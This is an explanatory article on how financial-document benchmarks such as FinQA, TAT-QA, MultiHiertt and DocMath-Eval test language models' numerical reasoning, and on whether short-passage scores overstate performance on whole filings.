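# Testing language models on numerical reasoning over long specialised documents

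## The task, the terms and the claim under test

Numerical reasoning over a document means answering a question by calculating a number from figures in the document's text and tables. Financial analysts do this when they work out a ratio or a growth rate from a company's annual report. Researchers use the same task to test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In the formal version in *DOCMATH-EVAL* (Zhao, Long and colleagues, 2023), the model receives a question *q*, the document's text *E* and its tables *T*, and must return a single number *a*.

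Tests of this skill, called benchmarks, differ in how much of the document they give the model. A short-passage test gives it only the excerpt that contains the needed figures, usually under about a thousand words. A long-document test gives it a whole report or a collection of reports. Several groups that build long-document tests argue that scores on short passages overstate what models can do with real documents.

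Most of the documents in these tests are filings, reports that a company must submit to a regulator. In the United States the regulator is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Most public companies send it an annual report, Form 10-K, and a shorter quarterly report, Form 10-Q, after each of the first three quarters of their financial year. The SEC's *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q* describes the fixed order of topics in a 10-K. Item 7 contains management's discussion of the year's results, and Item 8 contains the audited financial statements with their notes. The figures needed for one calculation can therefore be many pages apart.

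### A worked example

Suppose an analyst asks, "By how many percentage points did the operating margin of Calder Pumps, an invented company, change from 2023 to 2024?" The SEC's *Beginners' Guide to Financial Statement* (2007) defines operating margin as income from operations divided by net revenues. It is the share of each dollar of sales that remains as profit before interest and income tax. The guide lists it among the ratios that investors calculate because financial statements do not include them.

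Calder's filing runs to 140 pages. These are the rows that matter, plus one that does not:

| Place in the filing | Row | 2024 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page 38, management's discussion, in millions of dollars | Net revenues | 560.0 | 510.0 |
| Page 71, income statement, in thousands of dollars | Income from operations | 58,800 | 61,200 |
| Page 71, income statement, in thousands of dollars | Income before income tax | 50,400 | 56,100 |

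A real income statement would normally show revenue as well. The example puts the two figures in separate tables, as often happens when the question concerns one division of a company.

The question does not give the formula, so the analyst first has to know it. She then finds both tables, picks the right row in each and reads off the figures for the right years. She converts thousands into millions, so 58,800 becomes 58.8 and 61,200 becomes 61.2. The margin was 61.2 / 510.0 = 12.0% in 2023 and 58.8 / 560.0 = 10.5% in 2024. The answer is a fall of 1.5 percentage points.

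Some slips are easier to notice than others. Dividing 58,800 by 560 without converting the units gives a margin of 10,500%, which is obviously wrong. Using the row for income before tax gives margins of 11.0% and 9.0% and a fall of 2.0 points, which looks reasonable. Swapping the years turns the fall into a rise of 1.5 points. A model might also report a fall of 12.5%, which is the correctly calculated relative change from 12.0 to 10.5, but the question asked for percentage points.

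### How the filing reaches the model

A language model reads text in tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Its context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. Amazon (2025) lists windows of 128,000 tokens for its Nova Micro model and 300,000 for Nova Pro, and Amazon's Nova Premier takes a million. The 801 filings that Reddy, Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues collected for *DocFinQA* (2024) average about 123,000 words. A filing of that length would probably overflow the smallest of these windows but would fit in the other two. *FinSAgent* (2026) notes that an annual report now fits comfortably in a long context window. Calder's whole filing, including pages 38 and 71, could go to the model in one piece.

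The gold evidence is the set of paragraphs and tables that the question's author marked as needed for the answer. For the Calder question, it is the revenue table and the income statement. A test can give the model the gold evidence alone, the page around it, or the entire filing.

Retrieval is a middle course in which software selects the parts of the document that seem relevant and the model receives only those. Reddy and colleagues' software cuts each filing into overlapping pieces of 2,750 characters, or about 509 tokens. A second, smaller model turns the question and every piece into a list of numbers (an embedding), and the software ranks the pieces by how closely their numbers match the question's. The language model then receives the top one or three pieces. This can go wrong with the Calder question because the words "operating margin" need not occur in either table, so a piece of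 management's discussion about margins in general may outrank the income statement.

### How the model works out the answer

In a zero-shot test, the model gets the question and instructions but no solved examples, and it has not been trained on the test. It would have to answer the Calder question without first seeing a similar one worked through for another company.

Chain-of-thought prompting tells the model to write out its reasoning and do the arithmetic in words, much as the paragraphs above did. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Fin-R1*, note that a simple instruction to think step by step can be enough to elicit it, so a prompt can be zero-shot and chain-of-thought at once. Program-of-thought prompting asks for a program instead, and a computer runs it to get the answer:

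```
margin_2023 = (61_200 / 1_000) / 510.0
margin_2024 = (58_800 / 1_000) / 560.0
answer = (margin_2024 - margin_2023) * 100
```

Using a program to do the arithmetic protects against calculation errors, such as a mistake in division, but not against selection errors, such as dividing a number from the wrong row.

An agent is a model that works in a loop with tools such as file search and code execution. Given the Calder filing, it might search for "income from operations", open page 71, find that revenue is missing, search again, and run the program once it has both tables. The harness is the software around the model that supplies the tools, documents and instructions. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "scaffolding" only for the instructions and tools that the model works from, but Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats "scaffold"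 and "harness" as synonyms. The Anthropic article also notes that a test of an agent measures the model and the harness together. If the search tool cannot read the tables in the Calder filing, the agent will fail however well the model calculates.

### What "overstate" means

The overstatement of a short-passage test is the model's accuracy on excerpts minus its accuracy on the same questions under working conditions:

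overstatement = accuracy (excerpt) − accuracy (working conditions)

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly from excerpts and 55 of the same 100 from whole filings. The overstatement is a net 25 percentage points. For example, the model might have answered 30 questions correctly only with the excerpt and 5 only with the whole filing, where a footnote clarified something.

The model, the questions and the marking must stay fixed, or the subtraction measures something else. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fin-RATE*, tested 17 models on US filings and found that accuracy fell by 18.60% when the task moved from a single document to tracking one company over several years, and by 14.35% when it moved to comparing companies. Both figures are useful for showing difficulty, but neither is an overstatement in this sense, because the questions changed along with the documents.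 DocFinQA comes closer, because Reddy and colleagues took 7,437 of the 8,281 questions in FinQA, the short-passage test that Chen, Chen and colleagues introduced in *FINQA* (2021), and attached each one to the full filing it came from.

"Working conditions" also needs defining, because people give documents to models in different ways. *FinSAgent* uses questions about company filings to compare a multi-agent system that plans its retrieval with a strong model that receives the whole 10-K. The retrieval system scored 3.32 for correctness on a rating scale. The whole-document model scored 2.98 and answered 64 of 143 questions (44.8%) fully correctly. A score on short passages can therefore overstate performance by a different amount for each way of working. The 44.8% would be evidence of overstatement only if the same model scored higher on the same 143 questions when given only the relevant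 excerpts.

Small differences between scores may be due to chance. Amazon approximates the 95% margin of error of a score *S* on *N* questions as 1.96 × √(*S*(1 − *S*)/*N*). For a score of 80% on 100 questions, the margin is about 8 percentage points either way.

### The argument in four premises

The case against short-passage scores can be set out as follows:

1. People read scores on short passages as evidence about work on whole documents.
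2. Short passages remove part of that work.
3. The removed part costs models accuracy.
4. Faults in the long-document tests do not produce the loss.

If all four hold, short-passage scores mislead the people who rely on them. Each can fail, and each fails in its own way.

Premise 1 is about readers, and examples are easy to find. Amazon's technical report lists one test under financial analysis, FinQA, on which Nova Pro scored 77.2% with zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, wrote in the launch announcement that the model "excels at analyzing financial documents". *Unlocking Data Value in Finance* (2026) reports 73.3% on FinQA, as well as 89.3% on TAT-QA and 80.4% on ConvFinQA, which are also short-passage tests. It presents the results as confirmation that its training method improves "complex arithmetic and logic in financial reports". Chen and colleagues aimed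 to automate the analysis of a large body of financial documents, but they built FinQA from single pages with at most one table, so it could not have included Calder's question, which involves two tables 33 pages apart.

This issue is called construct validity, the degree to which a test score supports claims about what the test is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) holds that researchers often report benchmark results as if they were general capabilities. Still, a careful reader may take a FinQA score only as a measure of calculation on a given page. For that reader, premise 1 fails, and even a large overstatement does no harm. *FINESSE-Bench* (2026) also finds that the leading models score close together on FinQA, ConvFinQA and TAT-QA, which limits what anyone can infer from these scores in practice.

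Giving the model Calder's pages 38 and 71 removes the search but still leaves it to choose the rows, handle the units and do the arithmetic. This is premise 2, and Jiang and colleagues make the same complaint when they write that curated excerpts shield models from the "semantic noise" of full filings. Such simplification is common. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. But they also recommend measuring the parts of a skill separately, so a test of calculation can legitimately leave out the search. Tests also differ in how much of the search they remove. *Show Your Work* (2026) uses 90 recent filings from 45 large companies and shows the model three pages in random order, which leaves a little of the search in place: the page with the answer, a neighbouring page and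 a random page from elsewhere. Premise 2 does not hold at all for a user who has already found the right page and pastes it in.

The loss of accuracy in premise 3 depends on how often the search fails and how many things the model has to find. Suppose a model answers 80% of two-table questions correctly when it has both tables, never answers correctly without both, and finds each table 85% of the time, independently of the other. It will have both tables in about 72% of cases and answer about 58% of the questions correctly, so a test that supplies both tables would overstate its accuracy by 22 points. If every question needed only one table, with the other figures unchanged, the overstatement would be 12 points. A model that always found everything would lose no accuracy through failed searches, though the extra text might still distract it. The rest of a filing can also help. If the excerpt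 left out a note explaining that Calder restated its 2023 income, a model that saw only the excerpt would use the old figure.

Premise 4 is the one a low score cannot settle, because a broken test also produces low scores. The answer key (the answers a test counts as correct) may contain mistakes, and the marking software may misread a correct answer. Zhao and colleagues call their accuracies an approximate lower limit because of such misreadings. Anthropic advises that when a strong model fails a task every time over many attempts, the most likely explanation is that the task is broken.

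Using the same questions in both conditions removes some of these problems. If the answer key gives the wrong margin for Calder, a model that calculates correctly loses the point with both the excerpt and the filing, so the error cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Contamination, where a model's training data included the test's questions and answers, tends to raise both scores and may hide a real difference between them. Pairing cannot fix a question that becomes ambiguous in the longer document. For example, "What was the change in operating margin?" has one answer when the model is given a single pair of tables, but at least four when a full filing also reports margins for three divisions, and the key includes only one of them.

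## What short-passage tests give the model in advance

Whether short passages remove part of the work (premise 2) depends on how researchers cut them from the reports. The argument mostly concerns four public tests: FinQA (2021), TAT-QA (2021), TAT-HQA (2022) and MultiHiertt (2022).

### How researchers built the four tests

Chen and colleagues built FinQA from reports from 1999 to 2019 by companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. They kept only pages with at most one table and dropped tables that had more than 20 rows or a complicated nested layout, which left 12,719 pages. They then hired eleven finance professionals on a freelancing site, who wrote up to two questions about a page, or skipped it if they could not think of a meaningful one. For each question, the professionals also marked the sentences and table rows that contained the facts needed to answer it.

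The same professionals recorded each solution as a program of up to five steps, using a set of ten operations. For instance, dividing 100 by 3 becomes divide(100, 3). The symbol #0 stands for the result of the first step, so a later step can use it. Of the 8,281 programs, 59% have one step and 33% have two. The average passage has 688 tokens by the researchers' count. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?*, put the average at 1,004, probably because their software splits text into smaller pieces.

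*TAT-QA* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2021) uses even shorter passages. Each consists of a table and the text around it, on average about five paragraphs of 44 words each. About 30 university students of finance and similar subjects chose the passages and wrote at least six questions on each. The researchers encouraged questions that people without much financial knowledge could answer. More than half of the 16,552 questions only require copying words or figures from the passage, and 42% require arithmetic. For the arithmetic questions, the students recorded the calculation as an ordinary expression, such as (11,386 − 10,353) / 10,353, and, where necessary, the scale of the answer, such as millions or percent.

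In *Learning to Imagine*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2022) made TAT-HQA by turning TAT-QA's questions into "what if" questions. One original question asks how a company's stock of finished goods changed from 2018 to 2019. The answer, in thousands of dollars, is 133,682 − 162,935 = −29,253. The new version asks what the change would be if the 2019 figure were 132,935, so the answer becomes −30,000. Finance students wrote 8,283 such questions.

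Zhao, Li and colleagues (2022) built *MultiHiertt* because they were dissatisfied with passages that contain only one simple table. Its excerpts are one to four pages long and contain two to six tables. Most of the tables are hierarchical, meaning that a row's meaning depends on the headings above it. The researchers hired 23 graduate students in finance and related subjects to write questions, and added 2,119 questions from FinQA for a total of 10,440. The average excerpt has 1,646 words, which is longer than a typical short passage but little more than 1% of the length of the average filing in DocFinQA.

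The tests differ more in how much the model has to read than in how much it has to calculate. For DOCMATH-EVAL, Zhao and colleagues rewrote samples from all four as Python programs, which allows a direct comparison:

| Source of the sample | Average words of text | Average tables | Average operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA and TAT-QA | 507 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| TAT-HQA | 314 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| MultiHiertt | 2,334 | 3.9 | 2.3 |

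### A FinQA question from page to answer

One FinQA question concerns page 23 of the 2013 report of Kellogg, the cereal maker. It asks what the company's underlying operating profit would be in 2014, in millions, if it grew at the same pace as in 2013. The page contains a few paragraphs about profit margins and a table of 12 rows. These are two of them:

| Dollars in millions | 2013 | 2012 | 2011 |
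|---|---|---|---|
| Reported gross profit | 6,103 | 5,434 | 5,152 |
| Underlying operating profit | 2,098 | 2,014 | 2,109 |

The model has to pick the second of these rows and the columns for 2013 and 2012. Dividing 2,098 by 2,014 gives a growth factor of about 1.0417, and multiplying 2,098 by that factor gives about 2,185.5. The recorded solution is:

```
divide(2098, 2014), multiply(2098, #0)
```

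This takes some judgement even when the model is given the right page. The model must read "pace" as a percentage, since adding another $84 million would give a different answer, 2,182. It must also know that "underlying" profit is Kellogg's own adjusted measure, which the table reconciles with the official accounting figure. Chen and colleagues' system, FinQANet, used one model to select facts from the page and another to write the program. The system selected the right row but wrote divide(2098, 2098) as the first step, so its forecast showed no growth.

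### What the cut removes

A short-passage test gives the model only the relevant page, so the model doesn't have to find that page or check that the document contains every figure the calculation needs. Having less text also makes it easier to choose between similar figures and keep track of units.

An analyst with the whole Kellogg report would first have to find page 23. FinQA's questions also need little searching within the page. Of all its questions, 46% depend on a single sentence or table row. Of those that need several facts, 55% have all of them within three sentences of each other, counting a table row as a sentence. Calder's revenue and income, by contrast, were 33 pages apart.

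Similar figures are easier to confuse in a whole filing because a company may report profit for the group, each division and the parent company alone. A later filing may also restate an earlier year's figure. MultiHiertt preserves some of this difficulty. One of its tables has three rows labelled "Product", which give 2018 sales of $2,894 million, $11,087 million and $7,329 million for three different divisions. A model that looks only for "Product" and "2018" could return any of them. Chen and colleagues left nested tables like this out of FinQA.

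Tong and colleagues find that financial agents sometimes fail because they confuse parent-only and group-wide figures. They object to tests built on small pieces of tables and instead give the model complete financial statements, with an average input of about 16,200 tokens. Their software still removes the narrative parts of each report, so the model does not have to search those. Pan, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Table Comprehension in the Wild*, also object to isolated tables. Their questions require models to tell similar information apart in real annual filings, but the excerpts average fewer than two tables each, so models face only a small part of the choice an analyst faces in a full report.

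Short tests do include unit conversions. In another FinQA question, the task is to calculate what percentage of a $1.4 billion credit facility one $945.5 million part represents. The correct program converts 1.4 billion to 1,400 million before dividing, which gives 67.5%. FinQANet divided 945.5 by 1,000 and got 94.6%. Both units were in the passage, though, whereas in the Calder filing they are on separate pages.

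Short passages also give the model no practice at declining to answer. The people who wrote FinQA's questions had the page in front of them, so the necessary figures should always be there. Tong and colleagues leave a necessary report out of some inputs and accept only "Insufficient information" as the answer to those questions. For example, a question about growth since the previous quarter has no answer if the model receives only the latest quarter. A model that has learned to answer every time may use the nearest available figure instead.

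### Scores of recent models

Models now do well on the two older tests. *FINESSE-Bench*, from May 2026, has these results:

| Model | FinQA | TAT-QA |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.7% | 95.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.3% | 94.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 79.2% | 93.8% |

Most of the progress on FinQA came earlier. FinQANet scored 61.2% in 2021 after training on FinQA's own examples. *Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning* (2025) lists GPT-3 at 14.4% when it answered directly and 26.1% with chain-of-thought prompting, and GPT-4 at 69.4% when it wrote programs. Scores rose only 3.6 points between Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.6. FinQA's test set has 1,147 questions, which gives a score near 80% a margin of error of about 2 points either way, so the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 is weak evidence that one is better.

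Models have little room left to improve on TAT-QA. They have more on FinQA, since the finance professionals whom Chen and colleagues tested reached 91%, although errors in the answer key may explain some of the questions that models still miss. Researchers continue to use both tests, which *Evaluation and Benchmarking Suite for Financial Large Language Models and Agents* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2025) gives as the examples of question answering on a public leaderboard for financial models.

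TAT-HQA has attracted less attention. NExT++, the research group behind the test, maintains a leaderboard on its *TAT-HQA* page. The latest entry, from December 2023, has 57.6% of answers exactly right. On MultiHiertt, Zhao, Li and colleagues' own 2022 system scored 38.4 on F1, which gives partial credit. These older results are weak evidence of what a 2026 model would score.

### Public questions in the training data

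A model may have seen some of these questions before. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a search tool for very large collections of web text and uses it to look for benchmark questions. Most of the questions it found appeared with their answers. Some tests had taken their questions from the web. Other questions reached the web later, when newer tests copied them or papers and blogs printed them as examples.

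Models may have seen FinQA's questions and answers during training. The dataset is public online, and the FinQA paper prints the Kellogg question with its solution. MultiHiertt and DocFinQA later reused thousands of FinQA's questions. Zhao and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by keeping the answers to DOCMATH-EVAL's main test set private, but the short-passage questions they adapted had already been public for at least a year.

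Including test questions in the training data can raise scores considerably. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a controlled experiment with SQuAD, a reading test whose answers are phrases from a passage. Models whose initial training included the test items word for word answered about 53% exactly right, compared with about 42% for models trained without them. Training on reformatted copies raised the score to 48%. An 11-point gain on FinQA would be larger than any gap between the three models above, but SQuAD involves no calculation, so the effect on FinQA may be a different size.

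Models can remember financial figures. *Profit Mirage* (2025) tested them on 2,000 questions about stock markets between January 2022 and June 2023, such as a company's closing share price on a given day. Average accuracy ranged from 85% on prices to 93% on the effects of major events. However, share prices appear on many websites, and a model has probably seen a particular row of an old annual report less often.

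The best evidence against memorisation comes from a different set of questions about annual reports. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) found that accuracy depended strongly on the text given to the model, which would be surprising if the model were simply recalling the answers. Models also ranked in much the same order for US and non-US companies. The paper adds that its reports would make up only about 0.001% of a typical model's training data, but this is weaker evidence, because any benchmark is a tiny part of the training data, including those that *Infini-gram mini* found there. The other two results make wholesale recall unlikely, but scores on a test as old and widely copied as FinQA could still be inflated by a few points.

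### Repeated kinds of question

Even a new question may have a familiar form. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), which uses both FinQA and TAT-QA, describes the task as finding one to three values and calculating a change, a ratio or a share of a total. Division makes up 45% of the operations in FinQA's programs and subtraction another 28%. About 20% of TAT-QA questions combine several operations. Zhu and colleagues' example of this type is a percentage change, which is always calculated as (new − old) / old.

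People who write test questions seem to prefer easy ones. During a pilot for MultiHiertt, Zhao, Li and colleagues noticed that their writers might prefer simpler questions, so they limited how many questions could have each number of steps. They also added the FinQA questions for variety.

The mix of questions can change a score greatly. If a model answers 95% of percentage-change questions correctly and 70% of all others, it would score 85% on a test where percentage changes make up three fifths of the questions, but 75% on work where they make up one fifth.

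TAT-HQA shows an extreme effect of changing the form of the questions. Li and colleagues tested TAGOP, which Zhu and colleagues had built for TAT-QA, on the "what if" questions without further training. Its F1 fell from 68.6 to 3.8. Training on the new questions raised it to 41.4. TAGOP could only choose from ten fixed operations, none of which replaced a figure in the table with a hypothetical one, so a modern language model should not fail in the same way. The result is better evidence about systems trained on a particular test than about models in a zero-shot setting.

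Knowing the most common template also helps little without the right numbers. Chen and colleagues tried a crude method that used keywords to pick two sentences, then divided the first number in one by the first number in the other. It answered 1% of FinQA's questions correctly.

### The case for short passages

Short-passage tests make it easier to tell whether a model can calculate, because the model does not have to search a whole filing first. Chen and colleagues ran FinQANet twice on the same questions, once with the facts it had selected itself and once with the gold evidence. Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 70.0%. Poor selection within a single page therefore lowered accuracy by about 9 points, and the 30% of questions the system still got wrong must have failed for other reasons. A test that used only whole filings could not separate these two sources of error.

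Short passages also take much less computation to run. At 688 tokens each, the passages for FinQA's 1,147 test questions come to about 0.8 million tokens. Giving the model a filing of average DocFinQA length for every question would take more than 140 million. The short passages are therefore much more practical for a developer who wants to compare twenty versions of a model during training. They help with other kinds of research too. *Confidently Wrong*, which looks for signs of wrong answers in a model's internal states, leaves out any passage longer than 2,800 tokens.

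Short passages also make the questions easier to check. Two outside professionals answered 200 FinQA questions for Chen and colleagues, and they agreed with each other 93% of the time. A reviewer of the Kellogg question can see every relevant figure on one page. A reviewer working from the whole report would also have to check that no other page gives a different figure for underlying operating profit.

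## DocMath-Eval: how it was built and what it found

Zhao and colleagues built DocMath-Eval from three sets of questions about excerpts and one set about whole company filings. In their 2024 results, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 86.0% of the easiest questions correctly but only 36.7% of the questions about whole filings, on which human experts reached 76%. A retrieval experiment in the same paper suggests that most of the difference between GPT-4o's two scores has causes other than document length, so the scores may not be strong evidence that short passages overstate what models can do.

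### Four sets of questions

The test has 4,000 questions. Each set's name combines a type of reasoning (simple or complex) with a length of document (short or long):

| Set | Source | Questions | Average words of text | Average tables | Average operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple short | FinQA and TAT-QA | 1,000 | 507 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Complex short | TAT-HQA | 1,000 | 314 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
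| Simple long | MultiHiertt | 500 | 2,334 | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| Complex long | New questions on filings | 1,500 | 34,589 | 72.5 | 4.9 |

A public portion called testmini contains 800 of the questions: 200 from each of the short sets, 100 from the simple long set and 300 from the complex long set. Unless noted otherwise, the scores below come from testmini.

"Complex" and "long" mean different things in different sets, so comparing two sets does not isolate the effect of reasoning or length. Questions in the complex short set count as complex because they are hypothetical, but they take no more operations than those in the simple long set. Questions in the complex long set take about twice as many. The meaning of "long" varies even more, as the average complex long filing has about 15 times as many words as the average simple long excerpt.

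The filings also vary widely in length. The median filing has about 25,100 words and 46 tables, so a minority of very long filings raises the average. EvalScope's *DocMath*, a documentation page for model-testing software, gives prompt lengths in characters. The longest prompt in the complex long set has just over a million characters. The shortest has about 18,700, fewer than the longest prompt in the simple long set (about 24,000).

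Only a small part of each filing matters for any one question. On average, the gold evidence for a complex long question is one paragraph and one table, in a filing with 752 sentences and 72 tables.

### How annotators wrote and checked the questions

Seven people worked on the questions. Three of them adapted the older ones: two graduate students, one in computer science and one in statistics, and a person with several finance internships. They removed questions that had errors or no numerical answer, and they added units to the wording, such as "in billions" in a question about American Express's average payment volume per transaction. They wrote the solutions as Python programs with named variables, whereas FinQA's notation, such as divide(100, 3), does not show what the numbers stand for.

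Four people who had worked or interned in finance wrote the complex long set. Zhao and colleagues gave them annual and quarterly reports from the SEC's database, which commercial software had split into text and tables. The writers skimmed a report, chose some figures, wrote a question that used them, marked the evidence and wrote the program. The annotation software then ran the program to check that it finished without an error and returned a number, but this check could not catch a program that used the wrong row.

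The writers earned bonuses for difficult questions. A question qualified if it drew on several tables, several sections, or both text and tables, or if it needed financial expertise or complicated mathematics. The bonuses made the test demanding, so a low score does not show how often a model would fail on the ordinary questions analysts ask about a filing.

A second annotator checked each new question by independently searching the filing for evidence and comparing it with what the writer had marked. The annotators found and corrected errors in 232 questions, about 15% of the set. Three reviewers then rated a sample of 200 questions from the whole test on a scale from 1 to 5. The final answer received an average of at least 4 in 97.9% of cases, compared with 91.3% for the completeness of the marked evidence and 88.5% for its relevance.

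### A question about a whole filing

*QWENLONG-L1* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reproduces two questions from the complex long set with the relevant parts of the filings. One concerns EV Energy Partners, which raised $300 million in March 2011 by selling notes, a form of bond. The important facts are in three consecutive paragraphs out of about 400 passages. The company sold the notes at a discount of $7.5 million and paid $0.9 million in offering expenses. The notes bear 8% annual interest, payable twice a year from 15 October 2011.

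The question asks for the "total capital cost", in millions of dollars, combining the offering cost and the interest payment in the first year. The answer key has 32.4. Written in the test's format, the calculation would look like this:

```
def solution():
    discount = 7.5
    offering_expenses = 0.9
    annual_interest = 300.0 * 0.08
    return discount + offering_expenses + annual_interest
```

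One model, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, found all the right figures but answered 20.4 because it counted a single half-yearly payment of $12 million. Wan and colleagues treat this as an error and say the payment dates were irrelevant information that misled the model. But the dates arguably matter, because with payments every October and April, only one falls within a year of the sale. If interest ran from the day of the sale, that payment would be about $13.5 million and the total about 21.9, which matches neither the model's answer nor the key. The key uses $24 million, the interest that builds up over a full year. The researchers' own model also considered the $12 million figure before reaching 32.4, and its reasoning ends with "I'm going to go with the full year's interest".

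The wording of the other question is also unclear. A company owes $4.9 million at 10% interest and may extend the loan from one year to two. The question asks for the total interest it will pay "under the new agreement". The answer key counts both years ($980,000), but the phrase could also refer to the added year alone ($490,000). These two questions show that a model can have all the right paragraphs and still be marked wrong. The researchers picked them to illustrate how models reason, so they are not evidence of how common unclear wording is in the set.

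### The 2024 set-up

The August 2024 version of Zhao and colleagues' paper covers 48 models from 17 organisations. The researchers tested the models zero-shot, with both a chain-of-thought and a program-of-thought prompt. They converted the tables to plain text, with a vertical bar between columns and a new line for each row.

DocMath-Eval limited answers to 512 tokens. This is enough for a short calculation, but a model that reasons at length could reach the limit before it gets to the answer. The models that answered the EV Energy question in 2025 are of a newer type that reasons at length before answering, and they used between about 2,200 and 10,000 tokens.

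The complex long filings exceeded the context windows of many models in the study, so the main experiment used retrieval for this set. OpenAI's Embedding 3 Large, an embedding model like the one described earlier for DocFinQA, selected the ten paragraphs or tables that best matched the question, and the language model received them in their original order. The headline figure of 36.7% therefore measures GPT-4o together with this retrieval system.

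The paper is inconsistent about how the models generated their answers. Its task definition specifies greedy decoding, in which a model always picks the most probable next token, but its implementation details give a temperature of 1.0, at which a model draws the next token at random according to its probabilities. A second run should produce nearly the same score with greedy decoding, but the score can change with random draws. The paper reports two scores for Llama-3-70B in what appears to be the same set-up, 28.3 in the main results and 26.3 in the retrieval experiment. Either random draws or a typing error would explain the difference.

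### Results in 2024

These scores are now historical, as later models have replaced all of those tested. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of them:

| Model and prompt | Simple short | Complex short | Simple long | Complex long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, chain-of-thought | 86.0 | 76.5 | 64.0 | 36.7 |
| GPT-4o, program-of-thought | 84.0 | 69.5 | 56.0 | 41.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chain-of-thought | 77.0 | 69.5 | 61.0 | 40.0 |
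| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, program-of-thought | 78.0 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |
| DeepSeek-V2, chain-of-thought | 82.0 | 69.5 | 56.0 | 39.7 |
| DeepSeek-V2, program-of-thought | 87.0 | 75.5 | 61.0 | 43.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, chain-of-thought | 60.5 | 39.0 | 28.0 | 15.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, program-of-thought | 71.0 | 52.5 | 41.0 | 28.7 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest on the complex long set, at 44.0. With 300 questions, a score in this range has a margin of error of 5 to 6 points, so Claude's lead over DeepSeek-V2 and GPT-4o may be due to chance.

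On the complex long set, all ten proprietary models (those available only through their developers' services) scored higher when they wrote programs, a method called program-of-thought, than when they used chain-of-thought. The average gain was 6.4 points. Zhao and colleagues attribute it to programs avoiding the arithmetic errors that models make in long calculations. But some models with downloadable weights did much worse with programs. Qwen2-72B's score fell from 27.0 to 7.0, probably because it often failed to write a program that would run.

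Chain-of-thought scores are somewhat lower on the larger test set, which has 1,200 complex long questions. GPT-4o scored 31.7 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 31.5. With programs, they scored 41.5 and 40.8, close to their testmini results. GPT-4 Turbo's score of 20.2 with programs on the larger set's complex long questions looks like a technical failure, since it scored 38.7 on those in testmini and GPT-4o's score hardly changed between the two sets.

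### Why the sets cannot isolate length

Comparing the table's columns from left to right does not isolate the effect of document length, because each set contains different questions. Between the simple short and complex long sets, the number of operations more than doubles and the number of tables rises from one to 72. The questions also come from different writers with different incentives. Models may have seen the older questions in training, and only the complex long set uses retrieval.

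Even the comparison between the two simple sets is hard to interpret. GPT-4o's chain-of-thought score dropped by 22 points from simple short to simple long, although the calculations have almost the same number of operations. MultiHiertt's hierarchical tables, with their repeated row labels, are a likelier cause than length, since the 2,300 words of a simple long excerpt take up only a few percent of a context window of more than 100,000 tokens.

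### The retrieval experiment

To find out how much of the difficulty came from retrieval, Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B the same 300 complex long questions with evidence of varying quality. They compared four retrieval methods. BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the question, while Contriever and two OpenAI models use embeddings. They also ran both language models with the gold evidence alone. All of these runs used chain-of-thought. The table includes some of the results, with recall as the share of the gold evidence that the method found:

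| Evidence given to the model | Recall | GPT-4o | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 3 from Contriever | 22.3% | 16.0 | 13.7 |
| Top 3 from Embedding 3 Large | 48.2% | 27.0 | 22.0 |
| Top 10 from BM25 | 47.9% | 23.0 | 20.3 |
| Top 10 from Embedding 3 Large | 75.8% | 36.7 | 26.3 |
| Gold evidence | 100% | 42.0 | 35.3 |

Finding more of the evidence more than doubled GPT-4o's accuracy between the worst retrieval in the table and the best. Replacing the best retrieval with the gold evidence raised accuracy by only 5.3 points, from 36.7 to 42.0. Two human experts, tested on a small sample of the questions, scored 39.3 points higher than GPT-4o with the best retrieval. Imperfect retrieval therefore explains about 5 of those 39 points, and 34 remain when GPT-4o has exactly the evidence it needs.

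Giving GPT-4o only the gold evidence turns the complex long questions into a short-passage test, with no filing to search. It still scored 44 points lower on them than on the simple short set, so almost all of the gap between 86.0 and 36.7 remains.

The model, questions and marking stay the same, so the gain from gold evidence is an overstatement as defined at the start. GPT-4o answered 126 of the 300 questions correctly from the gold evidence and 110 from the retrieved passages, a difference of 5.3 percentage points. The overstatement was larger for Llama-3-70B, at 9 points.

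Poor retrieval may lower the score of a model that calculates better by more points, because it only does harm on questions the model would otherwise get right. GPT-4o missed 58% of the questions even with the gold evidence, and retrieval caused a net loss of about an eighth of its correct answers. If a stronger model answered 84% correctly from the gold evidence and lost the same share through retrieval, its gold-evidence score would overstate its score with retrieval by 10 to 11 points. The small gap for GPT-4o may therefore understate the problem for later models, unless they also work with better retrieval.

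Arithmetic errors could partly explain why the gold-evidence score was so low. When GPT-4o wrote programs, it reached 41.0 with retrieved passages, nearly matching its score with gold evidence and chain-of-thought. The gold evidence may also have gaps, since the reviewers gave good marks for completeness to only 91.3% of their sample. Some questions, like the one about EV Energy, are unclear, and more evidence would not clarify them. The experiment does not separate these causes from an inability to work out what to calculate.

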